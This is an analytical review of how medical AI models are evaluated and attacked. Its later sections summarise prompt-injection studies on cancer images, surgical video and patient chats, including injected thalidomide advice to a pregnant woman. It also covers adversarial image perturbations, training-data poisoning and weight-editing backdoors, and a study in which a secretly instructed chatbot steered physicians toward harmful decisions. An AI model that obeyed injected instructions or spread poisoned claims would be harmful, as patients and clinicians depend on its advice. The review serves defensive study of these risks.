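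Most of the models did not score higher when asked to reason step by step. Some of the explanations described features of images that the model had never received, and others gave false reasons for a correct answer. A doctor therefore can't safely use a model's explanation to check its diagnosis.

### Sensitivity to wording

Patients make spelling mistakes, leave things out and mention things that don't matter. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested the first two with typing errors, with words that sound alike ("decease" for "disease") and with deleted words. The study used three models, three tasks and several strengths of each change, which gave 270 comparisons with the original text:

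- Performance improved in 14% of them.
- It fell by less than 5% in 42%.
- It fell by between 5% and 50% in 39%.
- It fell by more than half in 6%.

Joshi concludes that the models are notably robust because performance was stable or better in 56% of comparisons, but it got noticeably worse in the other 44%. The strongest changes, though, garbled the text far more than most patients would. Deleting words did the most harm. A model can infer that "diabtes" means diabetes, but it can't recover a symptom missing from the text. One of the three tasks was to judge the sentiment of tweets, so the average is weak evidence about medical advice.

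Irrelevant information seems to cause more trouble than bad spelling. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, built a system of software agents that keeps altering a test question in ways that should not affect the answer. The final version appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an account from the German research institute where several of the researchers work, describes failures in four areas:

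- **Robustness.** Models often gave up a correct answer when the patient mentioned an unrelated worry, such as a relative's heart attack, or when the question asked for the opposite.
- **Privacy.** They revealed identifiable health information when a request appeared well meant.
- **Fairness.** Their recommendations and their judgement of urgency changed with the patient's background, income or tone of voice.
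- **Hallucination.** They invented medical facts and citations.

The first of these results is close to a measure of worst-case performance, because the testing system makes the question harder when a model answers correctly. This kind of test can find weaknesses that a fixed exam would miss, but its result doesn't estimate how many ordinary patients would get a wrong answer. The hallucination result is closer to normal use, since the researchers asked difficult medical questions without trying to trick the models.

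### Accepting false statements

A model can also fail by treating false claims in its input as true. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, gave nine language models three kinds of text containing false medical claims. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the texts were real hospital discharge summaries with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases that clinicians had written and checked. Across more than a million prompts, several models treated the false claims as real medical guidance.

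The discharge summaries are the most worrying of the three, because hospitals want to use language models to summarise records. A pharmacist or nurse might question an invented instruction in a record, and a hospital that replaces several human readers with one model loses those checks. A summary that repeats the instruction is faithful to its source, and a clerk would copy it too, but the error can then reappear in the next summary, where it looks as if a second source had confirmed it.

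Becker's Hospital Review opens its report by saying that AI can't distinguish true claims from false ones in such texts, which is broader than a finding about several models. The nine models probably differed considerably, so a hospital would need results for the one it plans to use. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions in a document or planting false statements in a model's training text.

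### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, and the researchers submitted each one in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and comments that might sway the judgement of urgency.

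Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. They came from 15 scenarios, each written once with measurements such as laboratory results and once without.

| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
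| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 52% of emergencies, a figure that attracted attention but comes from only two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which the system underrated in 28 of 32 responses. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it underrated in five of 32. After a reviewer pointed out the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook cases: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases.

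Across all six emergencies, the system failed 33 of 192 times (17%). Neither 17% nor 52% is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because each depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The asthma result is still serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, and could blow out air at about 62% of the usual best rate. The system repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It appears to recognise emergencies with dramatic signs but to underrate one that is still developing.

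The 960 responses also provide less evidence than 960 independent tests would. In comments published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, a reviewer pointed out that changing the patient's details mostly left the advice unchanged, so the 16 versions of a vignette are close to 16 repeats of one test.

The exception was the swaying comment, which raised the share of responses with shifted advice from 3.3% to 13.3% in vignettes where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. Race and gender had no significant effect, which seems to conflict with what Pan and colleagues found. But the estimates are very imprecise: for clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, the data are compatible with Black patients having from half to more than seven times the odds of advice that wasn't urgent enough.

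ChatGPT Health can also interrupt a conversation to direct a user to crisis support. The researchers tested this with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the message appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Patients can't rely on this safeguard, because adding irrelevant laboratory results and vital signs could change how often the message appeared. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the same description included these measurements. In another, adding them made the message more frequent.

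A model's stated confidence is unlikely to help users spot these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had the chatbots rate their confidence in each answer to 112 psychiatric vignettes. They rated it "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they underrated.

### Did the exam format cause the errors?

The prompts in the ChatGPT Health study required the system to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. Real users don't impose these conditions. According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company keeps updating the model.

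*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) develops this objection with two replications. A single-letter answer omits much of what a written answer contains. In models whose internal workings are public, the researchers found that features linked to medical concepts were active while the model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter. This suggests that some errors arise when the model turns its assessment into a letter, although the researchers couldn't examine the internal workings of ChatGPT Health.

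Some of the published responses fit this explanation. In one, ChatGPT Health said the asthma was "unstable" and needed prompt treatment, but chose the letter for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In another, it told the patient with ketoacidosis, who had only mild nausea, to get emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed. A patient who read the whole answer may or may not act faster than the chosen letter indicated.

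Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real use would probably be no safer, because the vignettes were complete and well organised and patients' messages often aren't. Both this argument and the opposing one are reasonable. A chatbot that can ask questions may find out what a patient left out, but only if it asks the right question and the patient answers it. Vignettes can't show whether the benefit of asking questions outweighs the harm from incomplete or disorganised messages, so researchers need to test conversations with real people.

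### Conversations with the public

In a University of Oxford study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any other source they liked.

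| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models working alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a language model did no better than the control group on either question. The models had the medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition in almost every case when given the full description. The problem arose in the conversation, where participants left out details that mattered and a model's reply could mix good and bad suggestions without making clear which to follow.

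Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. A simulated patient reports symptoms in clear sentences and reads the whole reply. This is a problem for developers, who increasingly test chatbots on conversations with other language models because such tests are cheap to run.

The participants were acting out a description and were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it better because they have felt it, or worse because they are in pain. The randomised comparison still makes this much stronger evidence about public use than any vignette study, at least for these three models.

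### Evidence that the models do well

Several recent studies are more favourable. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products built for clinicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores on two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, which scores written answers against criteria from doctors. The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at a New York hospital had asked during their work. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

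| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items) | Clinicians' questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two columns are open to serious objections. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes OpenEvidence's complaint that other language models have already seen common benchmark questions, which would be data leakage. OpenAI created HealthBench, and an OpenAI model graded the answers in the first version of the study. After a reviewer objected, the researchers switched to a majority vote among the three general models, so each model helped grade its own answers and its competitors'. On MedQA, Claude and OpenEvidence differ by only three questions out of 500.

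The doctors' ratings avoid most of these problems, and all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the specialised ones. However, the questions came from clinicians' use of a GPT system, so they may suit general chatbots. The doctors found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

Specialised models can still be better at narrower tasks. Gu and colleagues list scores for writing chest X-ray reports of 1.10 for MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, and 0.63 for GPT-5, on a measure where higher is better.

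In two other studies comparing language models with doctors, both published in *Nature* in June 2026, diagnostic systems matched physicians. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary, reviews such studies and concludes that the leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected diagnostic and treatment decisions. It adds that most of the studies used simulated vignettes or structured case histories, which don't establish that a system is safe or effective with real patients.

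In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a study from the Boston health system Mass General Brigham, Rao and colleagues found that models often reached the right final diagnosis but were poor at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early, when they decide which tests to order. Most exam questions test the easier step of naming the condition once the results have narrowed the list to one, so a model can score well despite this weakness.

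### Are the tested models out of date?

Developers release new models faster than journals publish studies, and the studies in this field tested very different generations of them. Vishwanath and colleagues first submitted their paper with results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but replaced all three with newer versions before publication.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
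| *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* | Nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 |
| Gu and colleagues, preprint | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-VL2 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health in January 2026, running GPT-5-mini |
| Vishwanath and colleagues, final version | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, two clinical products |

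All the general models in the table now have successors, so the failure rates shouldn't be taken to describe today's products. The best evidence on whether the failures persist comes from studies that tested several generations of models in the same way. Gu and colleagues found that newer models were more accurate even under most of the altered conditions. But GPT-5 guessed at questions with missing images where GPT-4o had usually refused to answer, so a newer model can be worse in a way that its exam score doesn't show.

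Some failures depend less than others on the model's knowledge. The models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when working alone, so better medical knowledge could help only a little. To improve on the trial's results, a newer model would have to ask better questions and give clearer advice. It may well do so, but only another trial with people could confirm it. ChatGPT Health's weakness with asthma, by contrast, could disappear with the next update, and repeating those 32 prompts to check would take an afternoon.

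### Vignettes, benchmarks and real patients

Most evaluations test a small part of what clinicians do. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* cites a finding that 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records, while 64% focused on licensing exams and diagnosis. The paper introduces MedHELM, a set of 37 benchmarks covering 121 tasks that 29 clinicians helped define. Fourteen of its datasets are private, partly to keep them out of future training data.

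| Type of task | Range of scores for the nine models (0–1) |
|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 0.63–0.77 |
| Assisting medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did best at writing and worst at administrative tasks such as assigning billing codes. They also struggled to calculate medical values from a patient's notes. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a lower score for administration doesn't prove that models are less useful there.

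Written answers are hard to mark consistently. MedHELM uses three language models as a jury, and on 56 answers the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other, but neither figure is high, so small differences between models on such tasks mean little. The high score for communicating with patients also comes from written tests, and the Oxford trial shows how much can go wrong when a person has to use the reply.

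*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that developers should use benchmarks only to choose promising models, never to justify deploying them. It notes that many health AI systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. Researchers at Flinders University make a similar case in *Science*. According to The Medical Republic's *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*, they accept that the tools are becoming more accurate on messy cases but also want evidence on safety, cost and fairness.

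Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that a leading American research hospital and an Indian primary health centre need different systems, and suspects that helping the health centre would do more good. He also thinks researchers focus too much on supporting medical decisions when clinicians mostly want help with administrative work. A trial in Nairobi clinics has tested a language model in routine care, but such trials are still rare compared with studies of exam questions.

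## Who would attack a medical or biological model, and how well do the defences work?

An attacker wants a model to give a wrong answer, and looks for an input or a piece of training data that produces one. In the previous sections, only the contestants who exploited the scoring of the Virtual Cell Challenge wanted bad answers. How much such attacks matter depends on who would gain from a wrong answer, what they can access, and whether an easier crime would gain them as much.

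### Motives and access

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues gave an influential early account of the motives for such attacks in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), starting with American medical billing. Insurers pay according to codes that describe a patient's diagnoses and treatments, and they increasingly use machine learning to flag suspicious claims. Some providers already bill for more expensive services than they performed, a practice called upcoding, and Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

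Some of this behaviour is hard to classify. The Endocrine Society advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. It told them to list the syndrome's component conditions instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the codes to avoid rejection.

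| Possible attacker | What they might want | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or hospital | A higher payment | The codes, notes and images it submits |
| Insurer | Fewer approved claims | The model that judges the claims |
| Company running a drug trial | A better result | Scans or sensor readings taken after treatment |
| Doctor | A treatment that an algorithm would refuse | The patient's record |
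| Supplier of a health chatbot | More sales of a product | The chatbot's hidden instructions or training data |
| Criminal or hostile state | A ransom, or disruption | Networks, and files that come from outside the hospital |

Drug trials could offer attackers the largest single reward. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned as much as $1.67 billion four years after approval. Regulators sometimes accept a measurement from a scan as a substitute for patient outcomes. If a model makes that measurement, a company could profit from altering the scans.

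The doctor in the table might have a good motive. Insurers have used risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the drug might word the record to keep the score low.

The supplier of a chatbot is a newer possible attacker. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) examines attacks meant to make models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and recommend unnecessary tests. Users can't easily notice such a bias because they don't see the instructions that the supplier has added to the chatbot.

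Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal numbers. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs, or practise on a similar model and hope that the attack also works on the target. The 2018 paper points out that developers build most medical image models from the same few public networks, which makes practising on a similar model more realistic.

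### Has anyone attacked a medical model?

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. Much of the later evidence is researchers' demonstrations and hypothetical scenarios. In an interview about a review of data poisoning, Karolinska Institutet (2026) makes clear that the review's example of a coordinated attack on software that writes medical notes is not a documented incident.

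HiddenLayer (2026) reports that its staff needed two hours to find a serious chain of weaknesses in an AI assistant that writes up medical consultations. They did so after one of the company's researchers saw a doctor using the software. The company says the assistant documented visits for more than two million patients a week. If the account is right, a widely used tool was open to attack, but that isn't evidence that a criminal had exploited it. HiddenLayer sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

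The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Specialists often disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, so a fraudster who altered only borderline photographs would leave little for an auditor to find. But fraudsters have simpler options. If an insurer required a model to confirm a melanoma before paying for surgery, a dishonest clinic could send a photograph of another patient's mole. Finlayson and colleagues expect subtle alterations only after insurers learn to catch such substitutions.

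Attackers can also disrupt health care through ordinary computer crime, without deceiving a diagnostic model. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends reports a case from a 2026 radiology congress in which one phishing email forced a county's health service to work with pen and paper for months.

### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The usual definition for images limits how far any pixel can change. If x is the original image and δ the alteration, the attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's error as large as possible, subject to:

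|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

A common choice for ε is 4/255, which means each pixel can change by at most four steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. People can hardly see a change that small.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight and adds the results, and the weights are equal in size but some are positive and some negative. If each pixel changes by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and their total effect is typically √10,000 = 100 times that of changing one pixel. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, the effect is 10,000 times that of changing one pixel, or 100 times that of random noise of the same strength. Neural networks are more complicated, but parts of them behave similarly, and the 2018 paper gives this as the usual explanation for the large effect of small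 changes.

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a benign mole. A model classified it as benign with more than 99% confidence, but after an alteration to the image too small to see, the model classified it as malignant with 100% confidence. Their attacks also succeeded against models that detect diabetic eye disease and collapsed lungs, whether or not the attacks used the models' internal parameters.

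Medical images may be especially vulnerable to attack, partly because technicians take them in standard positions. An alteration therefore doesn't have to survive changes of light and angle, as it would on a road sign that a self-driving car approaches. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, cites two further reasons: medical scans have very similar backgrounds, and developers have few labelled examples to train on.

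The measured losses are severe, but undefended models for ordinary photographs also fail almost completely under strong attacks, so the losses don't prove that medical images are more vulnerable. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, attacked models that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. They measured the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is zero if the model gets no positive case right.

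| Attack | Image model | Text model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 93.7 |
| Small changes to the image | 0 | – | 92.3 |
| Words replaced with supposed synonyms | – | 37.3 | 33.0 |
| Both | – | – | 31.3 |

The combined model, which also read the text that accompanied each X-ray, performed almost as well when only the image changed. Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining two types of data makes models more robust. But the text included the radiologist's written impression, so the model could get the answer from it. A hospital wouldn't yet have that text for a new X-ray that it wants a model to read. The combined model also did slightly worse than the text model when the words changed.

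A doctor would notice some of these text attacks at once, such as an altered report that described a "cold-shoulder megacardia". Text attacks that produce nonsense are much less worrying if a person reads the report.

### Fragile features and the cost of removing them

A model may be vulnerable because it relies on patterns that are useful but easily destroyed. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested this in April 2026 on five public image collections:

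1. They trained a network on the original images.
2. They altered each image very slightly so that the network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, and they gave the image that class as its new label. To a person, the new collection looks like the old one with wrong labels.
3. They trained a second network on the new collection and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

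The second network scored 59% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. It would have failed this test if it had learned only from patterns that people can see, so the tiny alterations carried real information about the classes. Unlike these alterations, a shortcut can be easy to see, as a chest tube is.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. Developers attack their own model during training and penalise it for changing its answers, which teaches it to ignore fragile patterns. The table shows how this affected accuracy, averaged across classes, for two of the collections. The damaged images were altered by changes such as blur, noise and different contrast that were not designed to fool the model.

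| Training | Tissue, normal images | Tissue, damaged images | Retina, normal images | Retina, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Under attack, ordinary models were right at most 0.04% of the time, while adversarially trained models were right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the collection.

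In the tissue figures, adversarial training loses 12.5 points on normal images and gains between 57 and 74 points on attacked ones, so it improves the average result only if at least 14% to 18% of the images are attacks. No hospital has reason to expect that many, but a simple average gives no extra weight to the most harmful attacks.

Better performance on damaged images is therefore a stronger argument for adversarial training than security is, but methods that need less computation might achieve some of the same improvement. Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't train the ordinary models on blurred or noisy images. Doing so could narrow the gap. On pneumonia, adversarial training didn't help with damaged images. The images were only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than a clinical scan, and the damage was artificial, so the result may not apply to a change of scanner or hospital.

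Another defence is to detect the alteration. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that equipment should compute a digital fingerprint of each image as soon as it is captured. If the fingerprint no longer matches when the image reaches the model, somebody has changed the file. This doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and it works against every alteration of the file, including crude ones. It can't catch a clinic that photographs a mole at a carefully chosen angle, because nobody has changed the file.

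Hospitals may be slow to adopt even a simple defence. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a system of diagnosis codes from 1978, and the 2018 paper cites estimates that replacing it would cost a major health centre up to $20 million. Finlayson and colleagues also see a case for waiting, because rules written too early could protect against the wrong attacks and delay useful software. This objection applies less to fingerprints than to adversarial training, which protects only against the kinds of alteration that developers anticipate.

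### Are attacks on DNA models realistic?

The definition of an adversarial example is harder to apply to genetics than to images. A small change of brightness doesn't turn a benign mole into a melanoma, so a model that changes its answer is wrong. But the smallest possible change to a DNA sequence replaces one letter with another, and one such replacement in a haemoglobin gene causes sickle cell disease. A model whose output changes sharply in response to a single letter may therefore be correct.

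Researchers therefore need independent evidence that an alteration is harmless before they count a changed prediction as a failure. They can use variants that are common in healthy people. Because the genetic code is redundant, they can also replace one three-letter combination with another that stands for the same amino acid. This leaves the protein's sequence intact but isn't always harmless, because it can still affect how much of the protein a cell makes.

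Some attacks are even less realistic because they directly alter the numbers a model uses to represent DNA letters, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any DNA sequence. Such an attack can reveal that the model is unstable, but nobody could carry it out with a blood sample. A person who can edit a patient's sequence file could also insert a well-known disease variant, which would mislead a human geneticist too.

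Misuse of biological design tools is a different threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the screening of DNA orders as an important safeguard that needs to keep up with those tools.

### Instructions hidden in medical material

Attacks on language models need much less mathematics. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* explains that this works because language models receive instructions and data both as ordinary language. Older software usually keeps the two separate.

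Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested such attacks using images of 18 confirmed cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They added text to either the written request or the images to try to make the models report that the organ was healthy.

| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
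|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

For GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that a person would probably overlook worked about as well as clearly visible text. Even without an attack, the models missed many obvious cancers, so they were unfit for diagnosis. The percentages are rough because there were only 18 images, but the difference between attack and no attack was statistically significant for every model.

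Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and combining the two. None of these helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced successful attacks from 65% to 28%. The second copy was given the same image and had the same weakness, so its failure is unsurprising. An ordinary image classifier might be a better check because it can't follow written instructions, although small changes to the image can fool it.

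Some of the same researchers later tested models on surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | No attack | Misleading text in the request | Misleading text on screen throughout |
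|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant than its predecessor, and its answers sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the video. It still lost more than a third of its accuracy under both of these attacks. The attacks could also create false alarms. When text on the screen claimed that a patient was bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL correctly classified only 3% of the clips without bleeding, compared with 70% before. Asking the models to reason step by step about bleeding helped Qwen but made o4-mini-high worse.

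In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection in conversations with patients. Three small, cheap models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack, compared with 4 of 108 without it. In October 2025 the researchers tested three leading models on the most dangerous scenario, in which the attack promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in five of five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

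With only five attempts per model, even five successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 50%. The scenario also assumes a powerful attacker, whose malicious code in the patient's browser rewrites messages on their way to the model. Such code could instead change the answer on the patient's screen, which no improvement to the model would prevent. Instructions hidden in a scan or letter from outside the hospital are a more important test, because the attacker needs no access to the hospital's computers.

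All the models in these studies have successors. The comparison between the two versions of Gemini suggests that newer models may resist attacks better, but a hospital would need to test them to know by how much.

Until models reliably resist attacks, a hospital can limit the harm a successful attack causes. AuntMinnieEurope notes that an injected instruction can trigger real actions if the model controls other software. A model that only drafts a letter can do less damage than one that can also send it or change a prescription. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, recommends several layers of protection for the same reason. Restricting which records a model can open also limits leaks of personal data.

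### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, so the attacker doesn't have to be involved when someone uses the model. Alber and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper using The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, with false claims about vaccines. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores wouldn't detect the poisoning.

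As a defence, Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their software picks out the medical claims in an answer and flags the answer if the graph doesn't support them. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a positive predictive value of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless.

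That share would be worse if harmful passages were rarer in normal use than in the test, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. The check would also flag true discoveries not yet in the graph, and it could miss an answer that leaves out an essential warning. But it does not require knowing how the falsehood got into the model, so it works on accidental errors as well as attacks.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Measuring poisoning as a share of the training data can therefore be falsely reassuring, because it implies that an attacker would need ten times as much false text to affect a dataset ten times larger.

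*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, the 2026 review whose authors spoke to Karolinska Institutet, makes a similar argument for medicine. It cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough for an attack to succeed, whatever the size of the dataset. In its hypothetical example, an insider adds 250 altered scans to a million training images (0.025%), and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The hospitals take years to discover the cause because the errors look like familiar inequalities in care.

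The October 2025 attack taught models to produce gibberish when given a particular phrase, which doesn't show that 250 false documents can change what a large model says about vaccines. The phrase hardly occurs elsewhere, so clean training text doesn't contradict what the false documents teach. An enormous amount of accurate writing contradicts a false claim about vaccines, and more clean data would add to it. The number of documents needed probably depends on how much other text about the topic the model was trained on.

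Invented diseases are an extreme case, because no accurate writing about them exists. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition she had made up. The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake, but chatbots later described the condition as real. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat such a paper within days, without retraining. A knowledge graph should work well against this kind of contamination, since an invented disease won't be in it.

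Attackers can also alter a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) shows that changing 1.1% of a model's internal numbers can insert false medical facts while leaving its performance on other biomedical tasks the same. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false statements. A hospital that downloads a free model can guard against this by getting it from the original developer and comparing its digital fingerprint with the published one, which is much easier than questioning the model to find false facts.

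### Can doctors catch a compromised model?

Hospitals usually count on a doctor to reject bad advice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested this in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint from October 2026. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries, all working in neurocritical care, made decisions about anonymised cases from that field with help from a chatbot. For some cases, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer the physicians towards harmful choices.

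| | Helpful chatbot | Misleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading chatbot, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected that it was steering them. More experienced physicians weren't clearly better protected.

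The experiment measured what happens after an attack succeeds, so it doesn't show how likely an attack is. The physicians also read the cases on a screen, whereas doctors in a hospital can examine the patient and ask a colleague. But each physician worked with both versions of the chatbot, so differences between physicians can't explain the result. The finding is a particular problem for defences that consist of a doctor approving each answer. Clusmann and colleagues recommend keeping human experts involved. This may still work if the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the model's advice, but the experiment didn't test that.

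### Attacks compared with accidents

Accidental failures have done far more documented damage than attacks on models. The first version of Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, although doctors recognised many of those patients themselves. A hospital that spent its whole safety budget on defences against hidden instructions and altered pixels would not have addressed this problem.

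This comparison leaves out some reasons to take attacks seriously. An attacker can choose which patient to target and what error the model makes. A poisoned model can reach every hospital that buys it, and its mistakes may look like ordinary ones. The risk is also growing because hospitals are giving language models more documents to read and more software to control.

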